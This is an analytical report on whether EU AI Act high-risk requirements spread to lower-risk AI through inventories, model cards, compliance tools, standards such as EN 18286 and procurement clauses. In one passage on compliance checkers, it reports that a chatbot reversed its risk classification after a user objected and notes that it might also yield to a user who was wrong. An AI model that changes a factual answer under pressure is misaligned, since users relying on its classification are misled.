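The US federal government has the best public record of a large AI inventory. Its agencies must list their AI uses and complete a questionnaire on each. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares three yearly releases. The list grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, and the share of entries that named the AI technique rose from 44% to 99%. A mandatory standard form can evidently produce a basic record for thousands of ordinary systems.

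The more demanding questions apply to far fewer systems. In 2025, agencies had to answer those on training, testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed uses they had classed as "high-impact", so one answer determined whether much of the form applied. Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that agencies had classed in 2024 as affecting rights or safety. A year later, 44 had left the top category, and agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Of these, 28 moved directly to the ordinary category, and agencies gave no reason for 18 of those moves. Agencies also classed similar systems differently. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 list, and only one of the two agencies classed it as high-impact.

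This government register is better evidence of how inventories work than of what companies would choose, because its rules fix the questions and an agency may have assessed a system without having to report it. But a company that buys a platform because of the AI Act would probably set up a similar switch, since the Act's duties also depend on a system's category. Even with the switch on, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 45% of deployed high-impact uses. Most of those blanks were at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

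### Model cards and suppliers' documents

The AI Act's legislators wanted voluntary codes to draw on model cards, which researchers at Google introduced in 2019. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, later built a template for them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found a card for 498 of the site's 500 most downloaded models. The practice predates the Act, so it isn't evidence of the Act's influence, but it suggests that providing a template where developers share models can make a document almost universal.

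The content is much patchier. The template's sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional, and a quarter of the 500 models had no safety-specific fields. Developers who did write about safety often gave a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how they had tested it. The amount of detail depended on the developer's habits and was almost unrelated to the model's popularity. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90% of 100 sampled cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but over 80% contained nothing on how to interpret its behaviour.

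Software can produce documentation for every model at almost no cost, but it can't supply information the developer never recorded. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 automatically generated "bills of materials", machine-readable lists of what a model consists of. They averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and only 19.5% for the part that draws on model cards.

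The documents that model suppliers pass to their customers may be the most effective part of this channel. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about the model's capabilities and limitations. The duty applies to the model, so the software company receives the same information for its summariser as for its CV tool. However, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, and Chae and colleagues found that developers of open models rarely disclose in a standard way which other models influenced theirs. Suppliers can also describe only the model, so their documents don't cover how well the summariser works in a noisy meeting room.

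### What consent software did after the GDPR

The GDPR created a market for consent-management platforms, which show cookie banners, record visitors' choices and, as *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) describes, can block tracking scripts and cookies. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to follow 11,364 European websites and found that the share using such a platform rose from about 12% in 2018 to 40% in 2024.

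The tools' default settings had limited influence. The researchers looked for a button to reject cookies, which they treat as a legal requirement for sites that track visitors. Among sites that had a banner throughout, the share with such a button rose from 3% to 31%. In 2024 the share was 55% for banners from Cookiebot, 49% for OneTrust and 13% for a simpler product called Cookies Consent, compared with 27% for banners that sites had built themselves. These differences could come from the software or from the kind of owner who buys it. But the share rose similarly on sites with no platform. And when noyb complained about 500 sites that used OneTrust, 42% of them fixed their problems within about three months. Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners drove the improvement and the platforms contributed little. If default settings often failed to produce a legally required button,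 a default form for optional risk assessments may not achieve much either.

The same software made it easy to treat visitors differently. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) describes a platform, illow.io, that chooses the consent banner based on the visitor's location. Visitors covered by the GDPR get a "Reject All" button, while those from places with no specific regulation get a default banner without one and have to open a second window to refuse anything. The Brussels effect relies on two versions being expensive to maintain, but this vendor supplies both in one product.

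Many websites offer different privacy options depending on the visitor's location. In *Cross-Jurisdictional Compliance with Privacy Laws*, Smeets, Campobasso and Zannone visited 535 sites from the EU, the UK, California and Canada and found that 26% did this, including 45% of American sites and 11% of EU ones. They take this as a sign that the Brussels effect may be weaker than people thought. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) studied a separate sample of 1,003 EU sites and found that 14% showed American visitors a different banner or none.

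These shares probably understate the difference in treatment. Smeets and colleagues checked only whether a site opened, whether it showed a banner and whether it had the opt-out link that California requires. *RegTrack* (Prasad, Vora and colleagues, 2026) measured the tracking itself on 743 popular sites. Before the visitor clicked anything, a site contacted an average of 9 tracking domains for a visitor in France and 49 for one in Ohio.

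A consent platform can work out a visitor's country from an internet address, but an AI system's risk category depends on its intended use, so someone has to describe the system and apply the law to it. Unless software can do both reliably, it won't make separating AI systems by risk as easy as separating website visitors by country.

### How well software classifies AI systems

Several free tools claim to check compliance with the EU AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) found 45 checkers and examined 12, including the European Commission's own. Of those 12, eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots and two analyse documents or test results. The researchers ran six invented cases, including a CV screener, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, through the eight questionnaires and analysed the resulting 48 reports.

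Ten of the 12 tools cover the classification of high-risk systems, but only four or five cover each of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The tools are therefore more useful for finding out whether the strict rules apply than for following them, which favours treating high-risk and lower-risk systems differently.

Tao and colleagues describe some clear mistakes, but they give no overall error rate or rate of agreement between the tools because they did not determine the correct legal answer for every case. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only its use by law enforcement in public places, so someone with a lawful system had to answer inaccurately to continue. A chatbot running on GPT-4o classed a system as prohibited, while the same chatbot running on GPT-5 correctly classed it as high-risk. In another conversation,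 a chatbot changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The user was right, but the chatbot might also have changed its answer for a user who was wrong. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. Current language models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they still depend on an honest and complete description of the system.

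*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) describes TERE4AI, an open-source research tool that starts from a system's documentation instead of a questionnaire. A language model reads the documentation, including any model or data cards, and proposes facts about the system, each with a supporting quotation. A person can correct these facts. A fixed script then derives the risk category, and the language model writes requirements for that particular system with references to the Act.

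The researchers tried TERE4AI on a CV-ranking tool and a program that analyses medical scans, and it produced 250 requirements. Five experts in AI ethics rated a sample of 37, and a majority considered all 37 correct and complete. This is encouraging, but the experts were not lawyers, they rated each requirement only against the provisions it cited, and the study did not compare TERE4AI with another tool. All five experts agreed that the CV tool was high-risk, but they disagreed about how to classify the medical program. Three agreed with TERE4AI that it was high-risk, one considered it prohibited and one could not tell. The documentation of each system also established no more than six of the 44 facts that the script can use.

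Language models can also help to judge whether a system meets the requirements. In *AIReg-Bench* (2026), Marino, Hunter and colleagues had legal experts rate 120 fictional extracts from technical files on a five-point scale. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median in all but seven cases. Another, o3 mini, rated the extracts more favourably than the experts did in 54% of cases. Both models are now old. Disagreement among the experts may be a more lasting difficulty. Their agreement was only moderate, with a score of 0.65 where 1 means perfect agreement.

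### What companies do with a doubtful answer

Unreliable classification can make a company more or less likely to apply strict rules voluntarily. A product manager who knows that a "minimal risk" result may be wrong might apply them to a borderline product as a precaution. The checkers' wording might encourage this, since 65% of the sentences in an average report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". But a report that cites article numbers also looks like proof of diligence, and a busy manager has little reason to question a result that saves work.

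The second reaction seems more common, although there is little direct evidence. Doubt leads to extra safeguards only if someone notices it and has a budget to act on it. The US inventories fit this view. Agencies had to explain why any use they had presumed high-impact was not in fact high-impact, and the Justice Department gave the same sentence for all 32 of its entries. Tao and colleagues also warn that users may reword a description until they get the category they want, which would be deliberate under-classification.

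More accurate tools would not necessarily help lower-risk systems, because they would leave fewer doubtful cases. The clearer definition of a safety component has the same effect.

### Which requirements the tools carry

Whether software makes strict rules spread depends on how much it cuts the cost of strict treatment compared with how much it cuts the cost of sorting (s in the formula). In the earlier example, documentation and logging cost an extra €3,000 per lower-risk system and yielded €3,500 in benefits. If software made sorting and the second track free, the benefits would fall to €2,500, so documentation and logging would pay for themselves only if the software also cut their cost by more than a sixth. That seems achievable for records that a platform can copy from one product to another, but much less so for the work in the last column of the table.

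| Requirement | What tools can carry to the summariser | What someone still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | A form, a list of common risks, review dates | Decide which errors matter in a meeting |
| Data governance | The supplier's data cards | Check results for different accents and languages |
| Technical documentation | Versions, shared components, the supplier's model documentation | Describe the product's purpose and design |
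| Logging | A shared logging service | Choose the events worth recording |
| Information for deployers | A template and contact details | Measure the summaries' accuracy and describe their limits |
| Human oversight | A named person and a reminder | Design a way to check and correct summaries |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Tests of the shared model, automatic reruns after each update | Build test meetings and set an acceptable error rate |

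COMPL-AI, one of the 12 checkers, tests models by linking the Act's principles to benchmark results, such as those for resistance to cyberattacks. A result for the shared model is relevant to both products. Human oversight is harder to carry over from one product to the other. As one of the experts who rated TERE4AI's output put it, "creating a technical dossier alone does not operationally enable or assign human oversight".

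Coding agents could shorten the last column. TERE4AI's developers designed it so that an agent can call it while building software, and an agent could write the summariser's logging code, tests and documentation. That would lower engineering costs, which forms and templates barely reduce. But Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues have not yet studied whether the resulting code meets the requirements, and the company would still have to decide how many invented decisions it will tolerate per hundred summaries.

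## Technical standards

A technical standard is a published document in which experts have agreed on a way of doing something. A company deciding how many invented decisions to tolerate per hundred meeting summaries might look for one. The EU also uses standards to add detail to the AI Act's general requirements. For example, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard can describe how to measure accuracy and choose the level. If a standard written for the CV tool also suited the summariser, the company could follow it for both.

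### How a harmonised standard comes about

Since 1985, the EU has generally limited its product laws to essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission explained the procedure in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a request to a European standards organisation. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and the request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it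 meets the duties the standard covers.

Standard-setting has been slow for AI. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed, according to the European Parliament's research note. They also missed an extended deadline of August 2025. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of technical detail, structure, scope, and how they fitted together.

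The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, Smith dates the start of the project to October 2024 and the comment period to the winter of 2025–26. The final vote closed in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that the standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

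A week later, the other standards were still in development, including those on risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity. A company preparing its CV tool for December 2027 therefore has an official standard for its procedures but none for its tests. The language model that the CV tool and the summariser share also has no harmonised standard. According to the Parliament's note, the Commission has not requested one and refers developers of such models to a code of practice, which cannot give a presumption of conformity.

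The last step of the procedure gives a lower-risk system no legal benefit. Article 17 does not apply to the summariser, so the company has no duty under that article that it could be presumed to have met. EN 18286 may still be useful to the company, but that was equally true before the Commission cited it.

Citation could still matter if the company has misclassified the summariser. Suppose an authority finds that customers use it to rank job candidates, as the company's marketing suggests, and decides that it is high-risk. If the company had already applied EN 18286 to the summariser, it would have the presumption of conformity with Article 17 and less work left to do. In the earlier cost formula, this reduces L, the loss from a wrong classification. The reduction is limited because EN 18286 gives no presumption that the summariser itself is accurate or secure.

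### Whether EN 18286 is open to lower-risk systems

Providers of lower-risk systems may use EN 18286. According to the scope clause in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard is for organisations that provide AI systems, but is "primarily intended" for those that provide high-risk ones. The drafters added the second part after the October 2025 draft to make the focus on high-risk AI more explicit.

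Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, assessed whether each clause of the standard works for a provider with no high-risk systems. All three work for BSI, the UK's national standards body, which also sells training and certification. They concluded that about 47% of the clauses can be audited as they stand, including those on staff competence, suppliers, testing and changes to a system. Another 37% or so work if the provider reinterprets them. The remaining 16% lose their meaning because they concern the strategy for complying with the Act, the technical documentation it requires and the monitoring of high-risk systems after sale.

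The problem is that EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, includes meeting customers' expectations, and every product has customers. But the AI Act has very few requirements for a meeting summariser, so a poor one could easily meet them all. Naderi and colleagues warn that certifying its provider under EN 18286 could mean almost nothing. They see the standard as a useful management tool for such companies but not as a way to show legal conformity.

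They propose that the company declare its own baseline, a list of requirements it will be audited against. For the summariser, the baseline might include a maximum rate of invented decisions and a way for users to correct a summary. A voluntary code under Article 95 could supply such a list, and EN 18286 could supply the procedures for following it. This would fill a gap in the codes, since Article 95 leaves out the quality management system. This approach depends on someone writing a demanding code first.

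EN 18286 also does little to scale down the work for a low-risk product. The introduction to the draft allows providers to take their size into account, as long as they keep the rigour that the law requires. Smith notes that the draft had no specific requirements based on company size, although the drafters tried to avoid requirements that would be unsuitable for small firms. Naderi and colleagues describe the effort as proportionate to risk as well as size. But the rigour depends on the legal requirements that apply, so risk seems to affect the effort mainly through the Act's own categories. The company would have to design its own light version for the summariser, because the standard doesn't include one.

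BSI is nevertheless marketing EN 18286 widely. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) says that the standard "can help any organization" manage risk and build human oversight into AI systems. The announcement, dated 23 July, also mentions a presumption of conformity, which did not exist until October. BSI earns money from standards and certification, so its marketing is weak evidence of demand. Still, if auditors and consultants promote the standard to companies that don't legally need it, some of those companies will probably buy it.

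### Standards for an organisation and standards for one system

A management-system standard covers how an organisation works, including who is responsible for what and how it trains staff and corrects mistakes. Such a standard seems a natural way for strict rules to reach every product, because the developers of the organisation's low-risk summariser have the same managers and training as the developers of its high-risk CV tool.

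A clause in the draft of EN 18286 lets the provider decide which AI systems its quality management system covers, so a company could include the CV tool and leave out the summariser. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, also lets an organisation choose what to cover. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 covered four named services, including Amazon Transcribe, a speech-to-text tool similar to a meeting summariser. So companies sometimes include everyday tools, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that all of a company's AI is covered.

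Including the summariser would also require work specific to that product. Naderi and colleagues divide EN 18286 into two layers. The first contains the organisation's general arrangements, such as its quality policy, resources and regular reviews. The second covers the life of each product, from design and testing to monitoring and incidents, and requires separate evidence for every system. The company needs the first layer for the CV tool anyway, so extending it to the summariser would take little extra effort, but the second layer is the one that affects how well the summariser works.

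The standards still being developed on data, accuracy and cybersecurity concern the system itself, so they will spread less easily. Testing whether a CV tool ranks men and women fairly doesn't show whether a summariser can handle a Scottish accent. Some parts could still carry over, since security controls on a shared server protect both products, and a company can reuse a standard way of reporting error rates with new test data. But companies that extend standards to lower-risk AI will probably start with the management part, as the cost estimates also suggest.

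### EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

A company that wants to manage all its AI the same way has alternatives to EN 18286. One is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. Another is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The NIST framework is a voluntary guide that groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

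| | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended users | Providers of AI systems, primarily high-risk ones | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI |
| Risk levels | Depends on the Act's categories | No fixed levels; the organisation assesses its risks and selects controls | No fixed levels; the organisation decides how much risk to accept |
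| Showing conformity | Self-assessment for most Annex III systems, outside assessment for some others | Optional certificate from an outside auditor | No certificate; organisations describe their own use |
| Legal effect in the EU | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | None under the AI Act | None under the AI Act |
| Number of users | Too new for a useful count | Unclear | Unclear, since users don't have to register |

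ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework fit the summariser better than EN 18286 does. Neither depends on the EU's risk categories, and both let a company do less for systems that pose less risk. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company picks controls from a list and explains why it left the others out. It might apply the control on informing users to both products, but check training data in detail only for the CV tool.

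This freedom is one of the things that keep ISO/IEC 42001 from serving as a harmonised standard. Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to select from a list. The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because it has a different objective and a different understanding of risk. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will reach its goals, whereas in EN 18286 risk concerns harm to people, property or the environment. If the summariser attributes a redundancy plan to the wrong manager, a company following ISO/IEC 42001 might think first of the customer it could lose. (The standard does also require it to assess the effects on people.)

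EN 18286's fixed requirements make it useful as legal evidence but awkward to adopt voluntarily for a lower-risk product. Flexible standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 are easy to extend to these products but guarantee less. A company that uses ISO/IEC 42001 for its summariser has adopted some good practice, but not necessarily the Act's high-risk requirements.

The standards overlap, so a company that meets one need not start again to meet another. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 as high for planning, staff, management responsibility and record-keeping. In their comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 contains nothing on reporting serious incidents to authorities or on a strategy for legal compliance, and its data controls are optional. A summariser doesn't need most of what is missing. The company might therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for everything it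 makes, as a shared minimum, and add EN 18286 for the CV tool. This differentiation seems more likely than applying EN 18286 to every product.

### How earlier standards spread

Some older ISO management standards have spread widely, although almost no law requires certification. ISO's own survey counted about 1.27 million valid certificates for ISO 9001 at the end of 2022, about 530,000 for ISO 14001 (environmental management) and about 71,500 for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). Nearly every company holds information worth protecting, yet ISO 9001 had about 18 times as many certificates as ISO/IEC 27001. An AI standard could likewise be relevant to most companies but adopted by relatively few.

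Supply chains seem to account for much of the global spread of the ISO 9000 family of standards, which includes ISO 9001. Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, tested a common account in which European firms adopted the standards first and then required them of their suppliers, including those abroad. On this account, once exporters in other countries had certificates, firms that did not export to Europe began to get them too. Corbett's survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries produced results consistent with this sequence.

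In the first part of that sequence, the buyer imposed the standard, since the supplier needed the certificate to keep a customer. The second part is less clear. A local firm may have copied its exporting neighbour because the standard helped, or because its own customers had begun to ask for certification too. If AI standards follow the same path, the company behind the summariser will probably get certified more because a bank's purchasing department asks for it than because the company itself wants to.

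Certified firms also tend to do better. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. ISO 9001 adopters were far less likely to go out of business than similar non-adopters. Among the companies that survived, adopters' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

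These results don't prove that the standard caused the success. Levine and Toffel compared similar companies, but matching can't account for every difference, and a company with ambitious managers may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to grow. The certificate could also have helped companies win customers who insisted on it, without making the products any better. That would still be a good reason for a company to get one, but the people whose words the summariser records would benefit much less.

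Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, come closer to measuring a change in conduct. They studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. This is encouraging because ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, mainly prescribes procedures rather than results. It contains no pollution limits, yet adopting it can apparently help a factory obey the limits set by law. The summariser is subject to few legal requirements of this kind, so the company would have fewer targets for better procedures to help it meet, unless it set its own.

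Each of these studies compares companies or sites that adopted a standard with ones that didn't. None shows whether a company that needed a certificate for one risky activity then extended the same practices to its safer ones, which is what we would need to know about a company with both a CV tool and a summariser.

### Paperwork, small firms and closed meetings

The most common complaint about management standards is that they turn into paperwork. An auditor can confirm that the company reviews its summariser every quarter without checking whether the summaries are any good. Boiral (2003), in *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage*, interviewed people in certified organisations and found that some went along with the standard largely for show. The improvement that Potoski and Prakash found suggests that certification is not always just paperwork, at least for ISO 14001. EN 18286 also offers some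 protection, because the company has to keep evidence for each system it includes. The complaint is stronger for lower-risk AI, because a company that writes its own baseline can set an easy one, pass the audit and display the certificate.

Compliance is a bigger burden for small firms because a quality policy, internal audits and regular reviews take a similar amount of management time whether a company sells two products or fifty. A small company that sells only a summariser would have to spend all that time on a product that doesn't legally need it. The Commission points out that Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. That may explain the effort to avoid unsuitable requirements, but the standard would still take up much of a small firm's time. A small firm without high-risk systems would probably do better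 to borrow a few ideas from the free NIST framework.

The drafting takes place largely in private. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, objected that JTC 21 published neither minutes nor a list of participants, although its standards become part of EU law. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of the standards organisations' code of conduct. The same code forbids participants to reveal who else took part, or whom they work for, when using information from outside the official minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, arguing that a few large companies dominate the work.

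In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission relied partly on a March 2025 JTC 21 questionnaire, which found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This figure doesn't measure influence, and outsiders can't check it, because even the Commission has no record of the experts' employers. Better evidence of outside influence is that experts from the European consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Anyone can also comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

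The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She also suggested ways the Commission could press the standards bodies to be more open. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

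More openness would help the public judge who shaped the standards, but it would probably not make them fit lower-risk AI any better. Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and the main legal benefit is a presumption of conformity, which a company that sells only meeting summarisers cannot use. Such companies have little reason to attend, so few participants may ask for a lighter version.

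## Public and private purchasing

A company that isn't legally required to document its meeting summariser may still do so because a customer insists. Suppose a city council wants to use the summariser to draft the minutes of its committee meetings. The AI Act requires very little of such a tool, but the council can add its own requirements to the contract, such as a risk assessment, a technical file, automatic logs and a way for the clerk to correct a summary. The company would have to accept them to make the sale.

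The company follows the high-risk rules here because a buyer requires it to. But once it has written the file and built the logs, it can choose to offer them to a law firm that never asked for them.

A single contract can make it worthwhile to treat a lower-risk system strictly. In the earlier cost example, strict treatment of one such system cost an extra €28,000. If the company treated only that system strictly, it would gain about €5,000 from avoided losses and satisfied customers. If the council refuses to buy the summariser without strict treatment, a profit of more than €23,000 on the sale would cover the rest of the cost.

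### The EU's model clauses

Public buyers in the EU can take such conditions from a template. The lawyer Jeroen Naves drafted an early version (Naves 2023, *Vorschlag für Standardvertragsklauseln für die Beschaffung von Systemen der künstlichen Intelligenz*). He based it on clauses that the city of Amsterdam wrote for algorithmic systems in 2018 and added the high-risk requirements of the proposed AI Act. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission released the current text on 5 March 2025. It includes a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI and a commentary on how to use them (European Commission, *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*).

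The clauses are optional. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) begins with a disclaimer that the text is a working document and "does not reflect an official position of the European Commission". In May 2026 an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026), still described the light version as a working document. Neither version is a complete contract, so a buyer attaches the clauses to a main agreement that covers matters such as payment, delivery and liability.

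The Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* quotes the commentary as saying that the light version is for AI that is not high-risk but "could still pose risks to the health and safety or fundamental rights". Software that scores permit applications, the legislators' example in the Omnibus, fits this description better than a meeting summariser. But Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* reports that the commentary also suggests some contractual safeguards for systems that pose no clear risk.

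Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* calls it "interesting" that the light version of the clauses imposes many of the Act's requirements on suppliers whom the Act exempts. The law firm adds that the commentary on the clauses acknowledges this "may not be proportionate or appropriate in all circumstances". The network had given similar advice with the 2023 draft, telling buyers in the Public Buyers Community's *EU model contractual AI clauses to pilot in procurements of AI* to assess case by case whether the clauses were "sufficient and proportionate".

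### How light the light version is

The table compares the high-risk version with the light one, for which it uses the European Commission's Swedish translation, *Standardavtalsklausuler för offentlig upphandling av AI-system utan hög risk* (2025).

| Subject | High-risk version | Light version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management, with tests before delivery | Yes | Yes |
| Data governance, for systems trained on data | Yes | Yes |
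| Technical documentation and instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic logs | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes, at levels the buyer fills in | Yes, at levels the buyer fills in |
| Correction of faults, proof of compliance on request | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management system | Yes, with 12 listed parts | No |
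| Conformity assessment | Yes, by the supplier before delivery | No |
| Help with the buyer's fundamental rights assessment | Optional | Yes |
| Help with explaining individual decisions | Optional | Yes |
| Information for a public AI register | Optional | No |
| Audit by the buyer | Yes, once a year or after a substantial modification | No |
| Rule on extra fees | No extra fee unless the contract allows one | No rule |

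The drafters mostly removed provisions on how the supplier organises its work and how the buyer checks it. The work on the AI system itself is almost the same in both versions. In this respect the light version resembles the voluntary codes in Article 95.

The light version may save very little for a company that already sells a CV tool, because it includes all the work covered by the official estimate of about €29,000 per system. A company with no high-risk systems saves much more, because it avoids setting up a quality management system.

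The light version has also become more demanding. Its article on risk management had nine paragraphs in Naves's 2023 draft and now has twelve, as many as the high-risk version. The additions include a duty to test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The drafters seem to have copied some text from the high-risk version without adapting it. The Swedish translation, for example, refers to "the high-risk AI system" when listing what the instructions must explain, and it mentions an initial conformity assessment, which the light version doesn't require.

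The article on data could be a practical problem for the summariser. According to a note in the clauses, the article assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets. A supplier rarely has such access for a language model it has bought in, so the company and the council would have to rewrite the article, for example by limiting it to the recordings the company used for its own tests.

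Under the high-risk version, the buyer can send an auditor to the supplier's offices, interview its staff and publish the conclusions. The light version has no audit right. The council can demand all the information needed to show compliance, but it has to judge the summariser mostly from documents the company wrote. According to Cooley, the commentary suggests audit mechanisms and AI registers even for systems with no clear risk, so a council that follows this advice has to add clauses for them itself.

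### Blank annexes

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who studies public procurement, has criticised the clauses since 2023. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he complains that the 2025 update changed almost nothing of substance. He had earlier called copying the Act into contracts a "conveyor belt for the shortcomings of the EU AI Act". If the Act is vague about what counts as sufficient transparency, for example, the contract will be vague too.

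The article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and refers to an annex for the details, but the annex contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. A council buying a summarising tool would have to decide how many invented decisions it will accept per hundred summaries, and few councils employ anyone who knows what is achievable.

Sanchez-Graells expects most buyers to cite a technical standard or negotiate the details with the supplier, which would leave the buyer following rules that others wrote. The council can hardly cite a standard for the summariser yet, because the only harmonised standard so far covers quality management, which the light version leaves out. The council would probably ask the company what accuracy it can promise and write that number into the annex.

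Another of his objections is that buyers may choose the easier version. In 2023 he feared that the Act would let providers decide for themselves whether a use is high-risk, and that buyers would make equally convenient choices between the two sets of clauses. The final Act does let providers exempt some systems on the high-risk list. He also warned that a buyer who starts from the light version may not notice what it lacks. (He counts corrective action among the missing items, but Article 9 of the light version requires it.)

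This objection is more serious for the CV tool than for the summariser. Until December 2027, the contract may be the only thing that requires a supplier to apply strict rules to a CV tool, so a council that picks the light version gives up real protection. For the summariser, the realistic alternative to the light version is often a contract with no AI clauses.

Sanchez-Graells also worries that unskilled buyers may become complacent and think that attaching the clauses solves the problem. Highly skilled buyers could have written similar clauses without help. He would prefer an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them.

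The argument for the clauses is that most public buyers need a starting point. A small council with no AI specialist gets a free list of subjects to raise, and EIPA's *Beyond the Buzzwords* presents the clauses as building blocks for such buyers. The draft also had some outside scrutiny, as Living-in.EU's *New version of Procurement Clauses of AI now available* reports that more than forty experts from public bodies, universities and the supply side took part in the review.

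Common wording also helps the rules spread. If fifty councils attach the same clauses, the company can write one technical file for all of them, rather than the fifty different answers it may need if each council writes its own. The blank annexes also help in one respect, because they let a council ask less of a summariser than of software that affects people's benefits.

The clauses seem more likely to produce documentation than good performance. A council can easily see whether the company delivered a file, but it needs someone on its side who understands the technology to judge whether the accuracy figure in the file is demanding.

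### Who uses them

There is little public evidence on the use of the clauses. On its *Procurement of AI* page, the Public Buyers Community invites public bodies to pilot them and send feedback. According to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, the network also encourages buyers to report their use to Public Sector Tech Watch, a public collection of examples of AI in the public sector. The collection had more than 900 examples in 2025, but they don't show how many contracts contained the clauses.

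Counting contracts would still not be enough to measure spread. The count would have to separate the high-risk version of the clauses from the light version, because a council that attaches the high-risk clauses to a contract for a CV tool is only adopting early the duties that the Act will impose anyway. It would also have to record which clauses the parties deleted and what they wrote in the annexes, because a contract with the light version and a blank accuracy annex would impose few measurable demands on a supplier.

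Slaughter and May doubt whether buyers can impose the light version on suppliers, since it goes beyond what the Act requires. Much probably depends on bargaining power. A ministry that buys 20,000 licences can insist on its terms, while a small town that buys 15 will usually have to accept the supplier's.

Demanding clauses could also reduce competition. In a talk on German procurement, Marxen (2025) discussed a contract term that makes the contractor alone count as the provider under the AI Act. He thought the term was probably lawful, but warned that bidders might add a risk surcharge to their prices and that it would greatly reduce the number of bidders. The light version shifts less responsibility, so its effect should be smaller, but it could still deter a small supplier with a good summariser and no compliance staff.

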